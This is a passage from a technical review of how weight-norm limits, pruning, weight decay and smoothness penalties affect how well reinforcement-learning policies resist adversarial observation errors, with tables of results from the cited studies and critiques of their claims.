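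The rescaled gradients still worked when $\rho$ included all the hidden layers, but normalising all those layers prevented learning. Dividing the network's output by $\rho$ failed in the same cases as normalisation, so the failure in these networks probably came from restricting the function rather than from smaller training steps. This supports the view that spectral normalisation also restricted the Pong policies too much. However, policies may be affected differently, because they only have to favour the right actions, while a value network has to fit the actual size of future rewards.

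Gogianu and colleagues measured game scores, not resistance to observation errors, so their result does not explain why the Sandwich policies became more robust. It does show that fixing a norm by design can improve an agent for reasons unrelated to the trained network's sensitivity. A useful control for the Pong experiment would be to train an unbounded policy with its gradients rescaled in the same way, then test that policy under attack.

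### Limiting the product of ∞-norms

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* reports an experiment that directly limits a product of weight norms. Each policy learned by imitating 100 recorded runs of an expert, so the limit could not affect which states the training data covered. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a limit can change the training data because a smoother policy visits different states while it learns.

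Each layer has a trainable number $c_i$ that sets its ∞-norm:

$$\hat W_i=W_i\,\frac{\mathrm{softplus}(c_i)}{\lVert W_i\rVert_\infty},\qquad \mathrm{softplus}(c)=\ln(1+e^c).$$

The softplus function keeps the norm positive. A penalty then applies when the product of the norms exceeds a target $L$:

$$0.001\times\max\Big(\prod_i\mathrm{softplus}(c_i)-L,\;0\Big).$$

This is a soft limit, unlike the bounded layers in Pong. With a target of 50, a product of 60 adds a penalty of only 0.01, so the product may end up above the target if that reduces the imitation error by more than the penalty. A robustness guarantee therefore has to use the product after training, not the target.

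The policies for three simulated walking robots had two hidden layers of 512 units, and those for CartPole had one hidden layer of 64. The researchers trained each policy with four seeds. They disturbed the observations with random noise, with errors from a network trained to change the action as much as possible, and with damaging errors chosen using estimates of future reward. The worst-case columns give the average reward under the most damaging of these three disturbances.

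| Task | Target product | Noise level | No noise, standard | No noise, limited | Worst case, standard | Worst case, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 0.03 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 30 | 0.03 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 0.03 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 0.10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

Without noise, the limited policies earned at most about 2% less reward than the standard ones, so differences in skill do not distort this comparison, whereas they did in Pong. Under the worst disturbance, the limited Humanoid policies kept 67% of their noiseless reward, compared with 43% for the standard ones. For Walker2d the figures were 52% and 32%. The gains in Hopper and CartPole were much smaller.

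Random noise barely affected Walker2d or Humanoid, even without a norm limit. The standard Walker2d policies earned 4,370 under random noise, 8 less than without it, but a learned attack of the same size cut their reward to 1,394. In these two environments, the norm limit was therefore useful mainly against adversarial errors. In Hopper, it also helped against random noise, raising the reward from 2,087 to 2,647.

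The worst-case rewards in Walker2d also varied greatly between episodes, with standard deviations of 1,551 and 1,689 over 300 episodes, both nearly twice the difference between the averages. That many episodes give a fairly precise average for the policies tested, but they come from only four training seeds, and another four might give a different result.

Lower targets generally made the policies more robust, but a target that was too low made the policy imitate the expert poorly even without noise, and one that was too high left it behaving like the standard policy. The targets in the table differ by a factor of ten between tasks, so an engineer can't use the study to pick a safe value of the norm product for a new task.

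This is the most direct evidence that limiting a norm product can make a policy more robust, because training changed the norms while the recipe stayed fixed. It does not show that the product ranks policies well after ordinary training, since the limit may also have changed the solution that training found.

### A policy whose weights never change

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, used a network in which training changes only the biases. Unit $k$ in a layer adds its own vector of biases to the inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum:

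$$x_k^{\text{new}}=\sum_i(1-\rho)\rho^{\,i-1}\,\big|x+b^{(k)}\big|_{[i]} .$$

Here $|\cdot|_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest absolute value, and $\rho$ is a fixed setting between 0 and 1. If $\rho=0$, the unit outputs only the largest absolute value, which is the $\ell_\infty$ distance from $x$ to the stored point $-b^{(k)}$.

If no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no sorted value does either. The weights add up to at most 1, so the output also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Two policies of the same shape have identical weights, so the product of weight norms is the same for both, however differently they behave.

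The margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest action scores, can distinguish them. An error of $\varepsilon$ can lower the best score by $\varepsilon$ and raise another by $\varepsilon$. If the margin is 0.4, no error below 0.2 can change the action. In general, an error smaller than half the margin is guaranteed not to change the action, and one can compute this threshold from the network's output without searching for attacks.

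Nie and colleagues formulate the training problem to require a margin of at least $2\varepsilon$ in every state. A policy over a continuous range of observations can meet this requirement only if it always takes the same action. The action scores change continuously, so two actions must tie somewhere between a region where one is best and a region where the other is. In practice, they measured the share of visited states in which the action was guaranteed not to change. On four Atari games, this share was above 99.6% for errors of up to 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

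Attacks five times as large also did little damage. In *RoadRunner*, the average reward fell from 43,697 to 40,905, while a standard agent's fell from 43,390 to zero. The best competing method in that test averaged 31,545 under attack. In *BankHeist*, the reward fell only from 1,324 to 1,318.

Nie and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy, recorded up to 100,000 of its decisions and trained the bounded network to copy them, with an extra loss term that rewarded large margins. The gains could therefore come from the architecture, the copying, the margin term or a combination. Training an ordinary network on the same decisions with the same margin term would help show how much the architecture contributed, but their results do not include this comparison.

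They also attacked the same policies on both training levels and new ones, which is part of the test missing from the comparison of norms and generalisation. In *Jumper*, a game with generated levels, an attack of 5/255 reduced the ordinary policy's score on training levels from 8.69 to 3.42, while the bounded policy stayed at 9.10. Yet without an attack, their generalisation gaps were almost identical, at 4.47 and 4.45. In *CoinRun* the gap fell from 1.66 to 1.07.

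In *Jumper*, the bounded network resisted observation errors but did not generalise better to new levels. Copying may partly explain this, because the network learned from a teacher that already had a large generalisation gap.

### A humanoid robot

A policy that walks well in simulation may make a real legged robot vibrate, because simulated motors can follow abrupt changes in torque that real motors can't. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Lipschitz bound prevents this vibration on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid. The policy set the torques of 12 leg joints 250 times a second.

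The policy network had two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units. Every layer was normalised, and the last was multiplied by a coefficient, which is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the mean action. Policies were trained with three seeds for each setting. Training also included random sensor errors, delays and changes in the robot's mass, so the bound was added to ordinary robustness training.

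| Coefficient | Change in torque per step (simulation) | Velocity error (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| No bound | 27.4 | 0.0037 |
| 1.0 | 21.3 | 0.0035 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 0.0037 |
| 0.2 | 9.3 | 0.0039 |
| 0.1 | failed to learn | failed to learn |

As in the pendulum task, tightening the bound made control smoother, but too tight a bound prevented the policy from doing the task at all. On the real robot, the policies without a bound vibrated and failed to walk in all three tests, while those with a coefficient of 0.2 walked without visible vibration.

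The bound's harm to velocity tracking was clearer on the real robot than in simulation. When the robot had to walk forward at 0.25 metres per second, its average squared velocity error was 0.0315 with spectral normalisation and 0.0155 with a gradient penalty, which also discourages sharp responses. In a combined test with targets of 0.1 metres per second forward and a turn of 0.2 radians per second, the policy with spectral normalisation had an error of 0.055. A robot that stood still would have had an error of $0.1^2+0.2^2=0.05$. The comparison is harsh because part of the measured error comes from the natural sway of walking, but this policy evidently followed its commands poorly.

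The joints also moved more slowly with spectral normalisation than with the other methods, which by itself can reduce changes in torque. Each test on the robot lasted only five seconds. Shin and colleagues did not add controlled errors to the real sensors, so they tested whether the policy could cope with real motors and sensors together, not how much observation noise it could tolerate. They also found that measurements in simulation, including changes in torque, did not always predict whether a policy would vibrate on the real robot.

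## Pruning, weight decay and smoothness penalties

Bounded layers fix a policy's maximum sensitivity in advance, while the methods in this section set no such limit. Pruning sets some weights to zero, weight decay shrinks all of them during training, and smoothness penalties discourage large changes in the action. If weight norms track robustness, pruning and weight decay should make policies more robust, and smoothness penalties should lower the norms.

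### What pruning does to the bound

Removing a weight closes one of the routes by which an observation error reaches the action, so we might expect a pruned policy to be less sensitive. The matrix $A$ from the earlier examples shows that the opposite can happen. Setting its last entry to zero gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;A'=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

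Pruning raises the spectral norm from 1.414 to 1.618, although it lowers the Frobenius norm from 2 to 1.732. Before pruning, an error of (1, 1) in the readings cancelled in the second output because the matrix subtracted one reading from the other. After pruning, the same error changes that output by 1.

A bound based on spectral norms can therefore get worse under pruning. Pedley and colleagues avoid this with their surrogate for the Lipschitz constant, described earlier. For each layer it uses either $\lVert W\rVert_F$ or $\sqrt{\lVert W\rVert_1\lVert W\rVert_\infty}$, which depend only on the absolute values of the entries. In the example, the layer's factor falls from 2 to 1.732. Their main theorem combines the surrogate with the value-loss bound to show that pruning a fixed set of weights never raises the upper bound on how much reward an adversary can take away.

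The theorem concerns this limit and not the actual loss, so the paper's title, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, overstates it. Consider a policy with two identical hidden units that cancel each other:

$$\mu(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)=0 .$$

Pruning can lower a policy's weight norms while making it less robust. The policy $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$, with two hidden units and output weights 1 and −1, always outputs 0, so no false observation can change its action. Pruning the second output weight leaves $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, which passes on every error in a positive reading at full size. The product of the two layers' weight norms, a surrogate for the Lipschitz constant, falls from 2 to 1.414, while the true Lipschitz constant rises from 0 to 1. The original policy is useless for most tasks, but units in a useful network can also partly cancel each other's errors, and pruning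 can remove that protection.

Pedley and colleagues acknowledge another limit. If training continues after a pruning step, the remaining weights can grow and raise the surrogate again.

They also bound the total cost of pruning under attack. The bound adds three terms: the unpruned policy's shortfall without an attack, the performance lost by removing weights, and the remaining vulnerability of the pruned policy. The middle term is

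$$\alpha\,c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{par}}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ contains the removed weights and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{par}}$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its parameters. This gives a reason to remove the smallest weights first. As a number, though, the term is far too large to be useful. With the discount of 0.99 and action standard deviation of 0.1 in their experiments, $\alpha c$ is about 79,000 × $R_{\max}$. If the parameters include the output biases, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{par}}$ is at least 1, because changing an output bias by 1 moves the mean action by 1. Removing a single weight of 0.01 then adds at least 790 × $R_{\max}$ to the bound, while no policy can lose more than 200 × $R_{\max}$. The best amount of pruning has to come from experiments.

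### Pruned policies under attack

Pedley and colleagues trained PPO policies with two hidden layers of 256 units on three simulated robots. After the first quarter of training, they gradually removed weights from both the policy and the value network. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, and a straight-through variant keeps updating the removed weights so they can return to the network. Saliency pruning removes the weights with the smallest estimated effect on the training loss, and random pruning removes weights regardless of their values.

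Four attacks changed every standardised reading by up to 0.075 in Hopper, 0.05 in Walker2d and 0.15 in HalfCheetah. The first used random errors. The second searched for observations with a low estimated value, the third for the largest change in the action distribution, and the fourth, called Robust Sarsa, for errors that led to actions with low estimated future reward.

For each method, the table gives results at the "sweet spot", the sparsity (share of weights removed) with the highest score when performance with and without attacks is combined. Returns are averaged over five seeds and scaled so that an unpruned policy's return is 1. All policies, including the unpruned ones, were trained with a smoothness penalty.

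| Task | Pruning method | Sparsity | Return without attack | Average return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Magnitude | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Hopper | Straight-through | 90% | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| Hopper | Saliency | 85% | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Hopper | Random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Walker2d | Magnitude | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Walker2d | Straight-through | 70% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Walker2d | Saliency | 30% | 1.20 | 1.13 |
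| Walker2d | Random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| HalfCheetah | Magnitude | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | Straight-through | 50% | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| HalfCheetah | Saliency | 85% | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |

In Hopper and HalfCheetah, pruning raised the return under attack by 22% to 35% and left the return without attack within 10% of the baseline, so those policies seem to have become more robust. In Walker2d, magnitude pruning raised the return by 33% without an attack but only 24% with one. The pruned policies walked better in general, but they did not lose a smaller share of their return to the attacks.

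Choosing the best sparsity level from the same runs used to report the results also makes pruning look better than it is. If pruning had no effect, and the scores at eight sparsity levels had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 around a true score of 1, the best of the eight would still average 1.14.

The paper's text describes the sweet spots as reproducible and places them at 30–50% for Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% for HalfCheetah, but eight of the 12 in the table lie outside those ranges. The paper also cites the worst seed of each method as evidence that the gains did not depend on lucky runs. However, the worst seed fell below the unpruned baseline in seven of 12 cases, and in one Walker2d case it reached only 0.22. It is unclear whether this baseline is the average unpruned policy or the worst one. If it is the average, some shortfall is normal, but the figures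 still do not support the paper's claim.

Pedley and colleagues did not compute the surrogate for any trained policy, so there is only indirect evidence on whether robustness tracked it. In Walker2d, robustness rose at first with pruning, then collapsed beyond about 50% sparsity. Unless the remaining weights grew a great deal, the surrogate kept falling beyond that point, so a lower surrogate did not accompany greater robustness.

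The comparison of pruning methods is more favourable to the surrogate. For a given number of removed weights, magnitude pruning lowers the Frobenius norm by the least possible amount. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, removing the smaller half lowers the norm by about 4%, while removing a random half lowers it by about 29%. The row and column sums also fall more under random pruning. In the table, random pruning has the highest average return under attack in all three tasks. This is only weak evidence, since the sparsities differ and training continued as the weights were removed. Pedley and colleagues also found random pruning the least reliable method, and reporting only each method's best sparsity favours the more erratic ones.

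The gains were largest against Robust Sarsa and the attack on the action distribution, at several hundred points in Hopper, and smaller against the attack on estimated value. Pedley and colleagues attribute this pattern to a lower global Lipschitz constant. But a lower constant limits how much the action can change for any error of a given size, however the error was found, so it doesn't explain why one attack weakened more than another.

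In an earlier experiment on video games, Graesser, Evci and colleagues tested random noise instead of attacks (*The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They compared sparse networks with narrower dense networks that had the same number of parameters, using DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. After choosing policies with similar scores, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 30 to pixel values between 0 and 255.

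In an analysis they call preliminary, Graesser and colleagues found that low noise made little difference. Under heavy noise, smaller networks generally did better than larger ones, and sparse networks did better on average than dense ones. With 10% of the standard number of parameters, networks trained with RigL, which repeatedly replaces the smallest weights with new connections, beat dense networks in every game. With 50%, the dense network was the most robust in *Qbert*, while sparse networks did better in *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. The sparse and dense networks had equal numbers of weights, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference between them. The sizes of the weights might, but Graesser and colleagues did not report norms.

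### Weight decay

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, acts on the total parameter norm directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 .$$

In plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the weight decay penalty multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so a weight shrinks toward zero unless the rest of the loss keeps pushing it away.

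Weight decay can reduce a policy's weight norms without making the policy smoother. In the earlier example with weights of 10 and 0.1, rescaling the units reduced both the total norm and the norm product but left the function unchanged. The penalty is lower for the rescaled weights, so in a ReLU network some of the decrease in norms can come from such rescaling.

Early studies tested whether weight decay helps policies in new environments. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on 500 levels of CoinRun and tested them on new levels. An L2 penalty noticeably reduced the generalisation gap, more than dropout did. Making the actions more random, with a larger entropy bonus or occasional forced random moves, improved generalisation further. However, the runs with extra randomness learned more slowly and so were twice as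 long as the L2 runs, which complicates the comparison. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, report that L2 regularisation and dropout helped networks learn features that transfer to modified versions of the same Atari game, especially after further training on the modified version.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, studied performance in the training environment itself. They tested four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. An L2 penalty on the policy network clearly raised the return in 19 of the 36 combinations and, at a well-chosen strength, clearly lowered it in none. Penalising the value network as well usually helped less than penalising the policy network alone.

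They also measured the norm of the policy network for PPO on Humanoid. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.)

| Training | Return | Entropy of the actions | Norm of the policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,485 | −10.32 | 30.73 |
| With an entropy bonus | 3,805 | 4.46 | 30.97 |
| With an L2 penalty | 8,148 | 8.11 | 8.71 |

The L2 penalty cut the norm by a factor of 3.5 and more than doubled the return. For a network with three weight matrices, the bound from the total norm falls by the cube of that factor, from about 5,600 to 127. Both values are far too high to guarantee any robustness.

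In Humanoid, the entropy bonus made the actions much more random but left the norm almost unchanged. In the study of the two chaotic systems, policies trained with more entropy tended to have smaller norms, but the bonus in that study fell to zero early in training, which did not necessarily happen in Humanoid. Weight decay changed the randomness of the Humanoid policy even more than the entropy bonus did. A later test of the Humanoid policies under noise would therefore have had to separate the effects of norm, entropy and skill.

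Liu and colleagues added noise only during training, multiplying all the readings at each step by the same random factor. This left the standard policy's return at 3,483 and raised the L2-regularised policy's from 8,148 to 9,006. They measured both returns on undisturbed readings and chose the noise level that gave the highest return. The experiment shows that a policy with weight decay can learn from distorted readings, and even benefit from them, but it does not test how well the policy copes with distorted readings after training.

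Later results are less favourable. In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024), a stronger L2 penalty did not help SAC policies cope with conditions that differed from training, and very strong penalties led to a policy that never moved and received no reward. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) tested weight decay in a controller whose units communicate by discrete pulses. Even a moderate penalty lowered its success rate. The paper attributes this to the continuous supply of new data during training, which meant that overfitting was not the main problem.

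None of these experiments tested whether weight decay protects a trained policy from noisy observations. Graesser and colleagues studied both weight decay and observation noise, but in separate experiments with different algorithms. Without noise, a little weight decay slightly improved the returns of both sparse and dense policies.

### Penalising changes in the action

Smoothness penalties work from the other end. They measure how much the policy's output changes under false observations and leave training to find weights that reduce the change. The state-adversarial penalty, which Zhang and colleagues derived from their value-loss bound, is

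$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{SA}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. It stands in for total variation, which is never more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For a Gaussian policy with the same fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ in every action component, it is simply

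$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\lVert\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, an observation error that moves the mean action by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.5, so the total variation is at most 0.5. As with the value-loss bound, a larger $\sigma$ lowers the penalty without changing the mean network.

When the permitted errors have Euclidean length at most a small $\varepsilon$, the largest divergence is approximately $\varepsilon^2\lVert D\mu(s)\rVert_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $D\mu(s)$ is the Jacobian. The penalty therefore limits the policy's local sensitivity in the states it visits, much like the gradient penalty that Shin and colleagues tried on their humanoid robot.

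The maximum over false observations is hard to compute exactly. A search by gradient steps may find a damaging observation but miss the worst one. Convex relaxation passes the whole set of permitted observations through the network and computes limits that the output can't exceed, though these may be wider than necessary.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) connects this penalty to two others, Radial and WocaR-RL. Radial trains the policy on its ordinary loss, but computes that loss using the lowest probability that a false observation could give each good action and the highest it could give each bad one. WocaR-RL estimates the future reward of each action under attack and makes the actions with high estimates more likely.

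For Radial, Andam and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\;a\sim\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\alpha^A\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})[s]\big],$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the policy under the worst attack. The term with the advantage $A^\pi$ estimates what the attack would cost if the policy kept visiting the same states. The total variation term allows for the different states that the wrong actions lead to, and it is the quantity that the state-adversarial penalty controls. A similar bound for WocaR-RL contains it too, which gives a reason to combine the methods. The paper also replaces the constant in Zhang and colleagues' theorem with the slightly larger, safe one given earlier.

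The weight of a smoothness penalty normally stays fixed during training. Andam and colleagues instead set a tolerance for the loss under attack, for example 20% of the return. Their algorithms, called RaC, increase the weight when a bound on the loss exceeds the tolerance and reduce it when the bound is lower. RaC-SA uses the state-adversarial bound, and RaC-Radial uses the bound described above. RaC-Mono requires that performance under attack not fall from one update to the next.

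Andam and colleagues used policies with two hidden layers of 64 units. For each method and task, they trained 2,328 attackers of three types, far more than in earlier studies. The table lists the return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging type of attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-adversarial penalty (SA) | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
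| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial + SA | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

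Adding the state-adversarial penalty to Radial or WocaR-RL raised the return under attack in every task, sometimes from near zero to over 4,000. The penalty by itself gave poor protection in Walker2d. A RaC method had the highest return under attack in each task, though it was not always the same RaC method.

Andam and colleagues trained many policies with different settings, tested the promising ones under attack and reported the one that did best, so an average training run would probably give worse results than these. The table also has no policy without a penalty, so the effect of the state-adversarial penalty alone can't be determined.

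The tolerated loss was not a reliable limit either. In Hopper, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial had a tolerance of 20% but lost 53% and 43% of their return under attack. These percentages are not exactly comparable, because the tolerance applies to discounted reward and the table covers whole episodes. Still, the algorithms could hardly have enforced the bound as written, since at a discount of 0.99 a 20% tolerance requires an average total variation of at most 0.001. In practice they estimate the constants from recent experience, leave out one term of the bound and rescale the gradients, so the guarantee no longer holds.

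### Robustness without smaller norms

Andam and colleagues did not report weight norms alongside these returns. Pedley and colleagues combined the same penalty with pruning but did not calculate their surrogate before or after pruning. Liu and colleagues measured norms but not robustness to noise after training. It is therefore unknown whether the policies that resisted attacks had smaller norms than the others.

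A low norm product guarantees a low state-adversarial penalty, because it limits how far the mean action can move, but a low penalty does not guarantee a low norm product. Suppose a controller with policy $\mu(x)=\tanh(wx)$ operates only near two positions, $x=-1$ and $x=1$, where the right actions are −1 and 1. The table shows what happens near $x=1$ with an observation error of up to 0.1.

| Weight w | Lipschitz constant | Action at x = 1 | Largest change in the action | Penalty at σ = 0.1 |
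|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00016 | 0.000001 |

The larger weight gives better actions and almost removes the effect of the errors, because it saturates the tanh unit at both positions. The curve is steep only in a narrow band around zero, where the controller never operates. Both a smoothness penalty and the reward would favour the larger weight here. The norm and the exact Lipschitz constant both rise fivefold while the policy becomes more robust, so a tighter estimate of the constant would not track robustness here either.

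Training can also reduce local sensitivity by changing the biases, which are not part of the norm product, or by steering the system towards states where errors matter less. Radial and WocaR-RL further weaken the link to weight norms because they take reward into account. A policy trained with them may therefore keep an abrupt switch between actions if it is harmless, as with the vehicle in front of the pillar, along with the large weights that produce it.
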